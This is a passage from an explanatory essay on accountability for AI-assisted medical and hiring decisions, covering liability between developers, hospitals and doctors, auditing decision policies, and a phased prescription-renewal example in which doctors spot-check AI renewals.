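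Liability gives developers and the institutions that use their models a reason to run these checks before anyone is hurt. It works well for harms like a dangerous prescription, where one patient suffers a large loss and has a clear reason to sue. It works badly for a hiring tool that slightly lowers thousands of people's chances, because few of them will know it happened. It makes sense to hold the developer liable for faults in the model, and the hospital liable for setting a bad threshold or giving doctors ten seconds per case. If the doctor is held liable for both kinds of problem instead, the developer and hospital that could fix them are not held responsible.

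### Answering for a case and answering for a rule

A doctor who reviews a model's decisions may be able to explain to a patient why her tablets were stopped. But the doctor can hardly answer a legislator who asks how many patients lose their tablets by mistake. That question is about the policy as a whole, and the doctor didn't choose the model's target or threshold and sees only a few of its decisions.

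A written rule makes a decision policy much easier to inspect. Anyone with the rule and the records can run it on every past case, change one item and count how many decisions change. An expert's policy exists only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, and the expert may describe it wrongly. The advantage is smaller for a large language model. Auditors can run it on as many test cases as they like, but they can't read its policy directly, and an update may change that policy suddenly.

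An expert can usually answer for a single decision better than a formula can, because a patient can tell a doctor something new and the doctor can change the decision immediately. But people can also see the exact reason for a decision based on a short points score, and a doctor who signs 200 approvals a day may remember none of them.

In the first of Utah's three phases, a doctor approves each patient's renewal and can answer for it. The later phases gradually move away from this. Suppose that in the third phase the AI issues 10,000 renewals, 50 of them are unsafe, and doctors check a random tenth. They will see about five of the 50, which gives a rough estimate of the error rate but doesn't help the other 45 or so patients. Those patients depend on the pharmacist, the complaints line, and whether the company looks for similar cases after finding the first five. A model makes that search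 possible. If the AI missed a drug interaction for one patient, the company can look for every other patient with the same combination of drugs, whereas a hundred doctors who had each made the same mistake would have to discover it separately.
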